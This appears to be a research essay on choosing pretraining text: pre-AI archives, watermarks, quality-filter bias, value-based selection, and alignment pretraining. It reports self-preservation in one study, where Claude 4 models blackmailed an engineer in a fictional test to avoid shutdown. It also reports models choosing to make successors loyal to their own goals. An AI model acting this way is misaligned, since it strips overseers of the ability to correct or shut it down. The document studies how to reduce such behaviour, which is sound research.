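Text from before 2022 contains almost no AI writing, and a developer can find it without a detector. Common Crawl is one source, and Portugal's web archive, Arquivo.pt, is another. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) built a 41-billion-token corpus of European Portuguese from 71 collections in Arquivo.pt. Extraction yielded 1.65 billion documents, of which about 148 million remained after filtering rules and deduplication.

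A model trained only on old text would know nothing about later events, laws or medicines. It would also learn from two decades of human clickbait. Small languages may have too little old text to train a model.

A developer could combine an old archive with recent pages from sources that use little AI. On .gov and .edu sites, AI text makes up about 6 percent of pages, roughly the share that remains after filtering with the example detector. These sites would add new laws and research but little recent everyday conversation. When the data contains near copies of a page, the developer should keep the earliest version instead of the latest, which is the usual choice. Keeping the latest would replace a human-written page from 2019 with a version that the site's owner has since lightly edited with AI.

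### Watermarks and provenance records

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists watermarks among the proposed ways to find and filter out AI-written text. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into halves before each token, and the model is made more likely to choose from one half. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting how many tokens came from the favored halves.

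In 200 tokens of human text, about 100 would come from the favored half, with a standard deviation of 7. If a watermarked model picks from that half 70 percent of the time, the count is 140, which is 5.7 standard deviations above the human average. A cutoff of 4 standard deviations would mistakenly flag only about 3 in 100,000 human texts, and in theory that rate is the same in every language.

The signal weakens quickly in short or edited text. A 30-token post from the same model would score only 2.2 standard deviations above chance, and rewriting half of the 200-token text would lower its score to 2.8. Both would pass as human at the cutoff of 4. The method works only if AI companies add watermarks and let other developers check for them. People who run an open model can turn the watermark off. The method also can't identify AI text already published without a watermark.

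Provenance records would list who made a text, when, and with what tools. They could also cover human writing, but publishers would have to create them and pipelines would have to keep them. *CORTEX* (2026) finds that the FineWeb, DataComp-LM, C4 and Nemotron-CC pipelines don't extract even basic information such as a page's publication date. A missing record wouldn't show that AI wrote a text, since most human writers would never make one. A spammer could also label AI text as human, and accurate records could expose people who need to write anonymously.

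Developers can use old crawls to identify some text that ChatGPT didn't write, without anyone else's cooperation. A passage in a 2020 crawl, for example, was written before ChatGPT existed. Developers could keep the date when a crawler first captured each text throughout the pipeline, but they would still need a detector for newer text.

### Whose writing the filters remove

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles were more likely to pass if they came from larger schools or from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter's scores didn't match other sensible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

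*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) tested ten filters on 10.3 million website owners' descriptions of themselves. Some quality classifiers selected largely by topic, and some language filters failed to recognize English from certain parts of the world. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites further evidence that quality classifiers may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

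More recent tests have found similar problems with topics and languages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas and found that FineWeb-Edu's usual cutoffs strongly favor some subjects, including science. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes three Arabic classifiers, each trained on different examples of good and bad text. On one test set, one performed poorly and another only moderately well. Recent evidence about writers' income, region or dialect is scarcer, so it's hard to say whether the newest filters show the same patterns that Gururangan and colleagues found.

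A filter can remove most clickbait and still narrow the range of writers in the training data. Suppose 20 percent of 10,000 pages are in a regional dialect, the rest are in standard English, and 30 percent of each group is clickbait. A classifier removes 90 percent of the clickbait. It keeps 60 percent of the other pages in standard English but only 20 percent of those in dialect, because few of the examples of good pages it was trained on were in dialect.

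| Method | Bait in the corpus | Dialect share of the other pages |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | 20% |
| Filter | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Filter, plus a random tenth of rejected pages | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| Filter with a separate cutoff for dialect | 6.7% | 20% |

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) recommends some randomness in selection, because no set of good examples covers every kind of good writing. In this example, randomness restores a little of the dialect but lets in a lot of bait. A separate cutoff for the dialect works much better, and Olmo 3's developers do something similar when they rank pages within each topic. But it works only if the developer can recognize the dialect and the classifier can tell good writing in it from bait, which would require examples chosen by people who read the dialect.

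## Choosing training text that reflects considered values

Developers could choose training text by asking people what they value instead of counting clicks, but no published study appears to have pretrained a model on text chosen that way. Platforms have tested ranking feeds by survey answers and by agreement between opposed groups, and researchers have collected ratings from varied groups for use in post-training. In pretraining, researchers have tested adding, labeling or rewriting text according to values they picked themselves. Training on such text changes how a model behaves, and some of the change survives post-training, though a small number of contrary examples can undo it.

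### Signals tested in feeds

The simplest alternative to counting clicks is to ask people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single posts, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the reader's time. Platforms usually survey a random sample of users, which includes people who rarely like or share anything, and predict everyone else's answers. At one platform, the predictions typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2.

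If a developer scored web pages this way and kept the top tenth, perfect predictions would raise the average survey score by about 1.75 standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Predictions with a correlation of 0.2 would raise it by 0.35. The developer might get a larger gain than 0.35, because the average opinion of many readers may be easier to predict than one person's answer.

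Short tests can mislead even a platform that cares only about activity. Facebook switched off some of the quality terms in its ranking, including one that penalized clickbait, for a random group of users. Those users were slightly more active than others after a month, but less active after two years.

Another signal is agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, a feature of X, lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's corrections. X publishes a note only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the formula that they developed at Twitter:

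predicted rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_rater is how lenient one rater is. f_rater stands for the rater's viewpoint and f_note for the note's slant. i_note is the helpfulness left over after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. The program estimates all of these from the ratings alone and uses no data on anyone's politics. In the 2022 version, a note needed an i_note of at least 0.40.

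Suppose 90 bus riders and 10 drivers rate two notes on a post about bus lanes. Riders have a viewpoint of 1 and drivers −1, μ is 0.2, and nobody is especially lenient.

| | Riders who find it helpful | Drivers who find it helpful | All raters | f_note | i_note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A simple vote would favor note B, but the formula selects only note A. (The real program also pulls every estimate toward zero, so a note needs more support than this.)

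In a survey of Twitter users, notes selected by the formula made people about 26 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. In an earlier wave, Republicans rated notes it selected about 10 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about 3 points more helpful. Users who saw notes in their normal feeds were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts. These results are good evidence that cross-group agreement can identify useful factual corrections.

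However, the rule leaves out many notes, including accurate ones. X had published 10.85 percent of the 2.33 million notes analyzed in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report in which 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation did not get enough agreement.

A corpus builder would also need far more ratings. Rating each of the 9.7 billion pages left after Olmo 3's deduplication five times would take 48.5 billion ratings, about 230 times as many as Andreou and Sirivianos used. In practice, people would rate a sample, and a classifier would learn to predict which other pages both sides would approve of.

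### Interviews, deliberation and wider panels

Surveys and ratings record quick reactions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord and colleagues (2024) propose a slower process that collects people's values and links them in a "moral graph". Each link contains a context and two "values cards", the second of which people judged wiser than the first in that context.

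For example, the context might be writing to neighbors about a cut to their bus service. One card could describe finding words that get people to act, and another helping people see who would be affected before they take sides. If participants judge the second card wiser, the graph gets a link from the first to the second. A developer could then have a language model rate pages by how well they fit the wiser cards, much as FineWeb-Edu's developers had one rate educational value. This hasn't been tested on a pretraining corpus, and the rating model's own biases could easily affect the scores.

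Klingefjord and colleagues argue that models shouldn't simply do what their operators want, because an operator might want addictive content. The same argument applies to a corpus that developers choose for its popularity.

Groups can also look for statements they agree on. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for doing this with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It uses a rule called max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. The method is practical for a few hundred statements. Developers could use the top-ranked statements as instructions for choosing training text, but there are far too few of them to form a corpus.

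Other projects widen the range of people who rate chatbot answers. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, combines ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries with their survey responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset to address a different weakness, which is that standard ways of collecting preferences can't teach a model some of the preferences people hold. If all the answers on offer are cheerful, for instance, nobody can show a preference for a blunt one. Solving this requires more varied answers rather than more raters. Both datasets concern answers to users' requests, so they are suited to post-training. Using them to choose web pages would mean assuming that people want the same things from a news article as from a chatbot.

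### Values written into pretraining text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) is the best-known early study of building preferences into pretraining. In its conditional training method, a developer labels text as good or bad according to a score that stands in for human preferences. The model learns from both kinds, and the developer later prompts it with the "good" label. Tomasz Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that models trained with such labels throughout did better on hostile prompts than models trained with them only for the last 330 million tokens.

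In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used larger models, with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness, then used language models to rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 as explanations with more context. In one example, a photograph of a lynching became the subject of a conversation between a parent and child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request, and then "moral education" articles about why such requests are wrong.

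Every model then received ordinary safety post-training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. The differences appeared only when the researchers trained the models further on harmless math problems, which tends to wear safety training away:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
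| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Warning labels added, and used to steer the output | 8.4% |

The timing of the labels mattered. When the researchers introduced them only in post-training, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested how text about AI behavior affects models trained on it. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text. For one version, they added AI-written articles, stories and textbook passages in which an AI behaves well in a high-stakes situation. These made up about 1 percent of the training text. The models then answered questions with two options, such as whether an AI that designs its own successor should make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

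| Training text | Bad option chosen, familiar scenarios | Bad option chosen, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Both models had identical post-training and a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On familiar scenarios, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose training text included good examples. The added text lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points. The answer a model selects in a two-option question can differ from what it would do with real tools.

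Developers may not need to change the whole corpus. Models trained on the good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining chose the bad option 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent for models trained on them throughout. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that starting safety interventions 20 to 60 percent of the way through pretraining often produced the most robust models.

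Most people would accept the values in these experiments, such as not helping with crimes and not deceiving the people in charge. Developers could apply the same techniques to engagement bait. For example, they could use a model to rewrite a lurid article about bus cuts as a plain one, label the original as bait, and add articles explaining how teasers work. We can still only guess whether training on this text would make a model's writing less manipulative.

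### The case for relying on post-training

A company can also write down the conduct it wants and train for it directly, as Anthropic does for its Claude models with *Claude's Constitution* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and future versions can train on the results. If this works well enough, the way the original training text was written may hardly matter.

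There is good evidence that post-training can reshape a model's habits. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) examined which questions made 29 lines of models give in to a user's opinion, and compared each model's pattern before and after post-training. On a scale where 1 is a complete match, the median was 0.03, so the pretrained model's pattern barely predicted the finished model's. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that different post-training algorithms gave models different values even with the same preference data. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial behavior in realistic situations also improved it in other areas, and that the gains persisted under hostile pressure.

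Later training can also erase what a model learned from documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, trained copies of a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. One copy got documents about well-behaved AIs and another got documents about badly behaved ones. Both were then trained to reason through math and coding problems. They still differed on questions like those in the documents, but they scored about the same on most chat tests. When they acted as agents, neither differed clearly on average from a copy that had not been trained on such documents.

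Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that changing a small share of examples can greatly reduce how often a model follows principles it was taught. They trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading runs. They then gave it 8,192 example assignments in which the crew the charter required was also the cheapest. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favor the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, although it endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

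Choosing pretraining text carefully may not be enough to prevent engagement bait, because a developer could then train the model on users' thumbs-up, as Meta did with its AI characters. If the charter result carries over, even a small amount of feedback that favors bait could outweigh the careful choice of text.

### The case for pretraining tendencies that persist

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that further training tends to move models back toward what they learned in pretraining, and does so more strongly in larger models and those with more pretraining data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to pretraining datasets being vastly larger than safety training datasets. The 2024 study did not test the effect systematically across a model's whole training.

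Pretraining can leave differences that an ordinary test would miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models whose pretraining ended with different text. The models later learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers equally well, but while learning it, the one that had seen safety text last lost far less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas the test let the model act on its own with tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In an experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and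 stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The same study found that the quality of post-training data had a large effect on misconduct. On a set of similar tests, examples in which an AI simply behaved well lowered the misconduct rate from 22 to 15 percent, while examples that also gave good reasons for the behavior lowered it to about 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised a user about an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test.

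Most of these results are consistent with post-training determining what a model does in the situations it covers, and pretraining determining what it does elsewhere. Baines and colleagues' model followed two charter rules about 53 percent of the time when it had only read them, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read them, so the documents helped but didn't replace examples. Post-training probably covers everyday requests well enough to keep clickbait out of most answers. Habits learned from the pretraining text are more likely to show up in unusual tasks, or after a customer trains the model further. These predictions are inferences, because none of the experiments used engagement-optimized text.

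### Who decides, and who gets heard

Someone has to decide whose considered values the training text should reflect. Maini and colleagues wrote the instructions for their moral lessons, and a Llama model wrote the lessons. Anthropic wrote its own constitution. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used invented documents to teach a model compassion for animals. A livestock farmer would probably write different documents, and the same technique could teach a model the values in those. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves open which values are best and acknowledges that people with bad aims could use its method too.

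Counting clicks doesn't avoid this problem either. Developers can at least publish the values they use, the questions they asked and a description of who answered. Anthropic, for example, lets anyone read and reuse its constitution. Publication doesn't give critics a say in the values chosen, but it lets them object to particular passages, which they can't do with an unpublished filter.

Careful reflection may also favor articulate people. A nurse who has thought for years about how to break bad news may explain those views less well than a practiced debater defends an opinion formed that morning. In a moral graph, participants compare values instead of debating them, which should help, but they still read the values as written text. An interviewer could draft every card in the same plain style and ask the person to approve it. Researchers could then check whether education still predicted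 whose cards ranked higher.

Open participation has its own bias, since a small minority of Community Notes raters cast most of the ratings. Paying a random sample of people to rate would be fairer than relying on volunteers.

### Whether a model must know bait to recognize it

A model never trained on manipulative writing might be unable to recognize it or explain it to a user. The safety experiments give this objection some support. Models trained only on the safest pages were easier to misuse than models trained on everything, and removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples. Li and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to make polite.

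A narrower corpus teaches a model less in general, which could also explain the result of the comparison with the safest pages. Clickbait is so common that no realistic filter would remove all of it. The practical choice is between leaving it unmarked and keeping some of it with labels or explanations, and the results for harmful text favor the second option.

### Whether agreement erases minority views

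Suppose a council wants to cut a village's bus route, and 90 percent of the people who rate pages about the proposal live in the town.

| Page | Approval, town | Approval, village | All raters | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanation of the plan | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Case for cutting the route | 85% | 10% | 77.5% | 10% |
| Case for keeping the route | 20% | 95% | 27.5% | 20% |

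A simple vote puts the case for the cut first. Max-min agreement improves on this by putting the explanation first, but a strict cutoff would then remove both arguments. That would hurt the villagers more if the town's view is already common elsewhere in the corpus.

Community Notes has a related problem. Its 2022 version dropped raters if fewer than 66 percent of their early ratings matched the program's provisional verdicts. This rule and a test of the notes people had written together removed about half of all raters. The rule kept out careless and malicious raters, but it could also exclude people who were often in the minority for good reasons.

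The result also depends on which disagreements the system can detect. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that caused the least disagreement along the second division and 11.7 percent of those that caused the most. Some notes may have gone unpublished because they were less helpful. Requiring agreement across both divisions would be stricter, while accepting agreement across either would let more notes through.

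Small communities can have a smaller share of their notes published even when raters don't disagree, because too few people rate them. X published 7.76 percent of Greek-language notes, which is below the overall rate, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that it would have published 11.68 percent if those notes attracted as many ratings as others. Adding Greek raters would therefore help more than changing the formula.

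A corpus can hold many pages, whereas a reader sees only one note under a post. The corpus can therefore include the best pages from each group and use agreement between groups to judge narrower questions, such as whether a page describes its opponents fairly. Villagers might say that an article in favor of the cut treats them fairly and still disagree with it.
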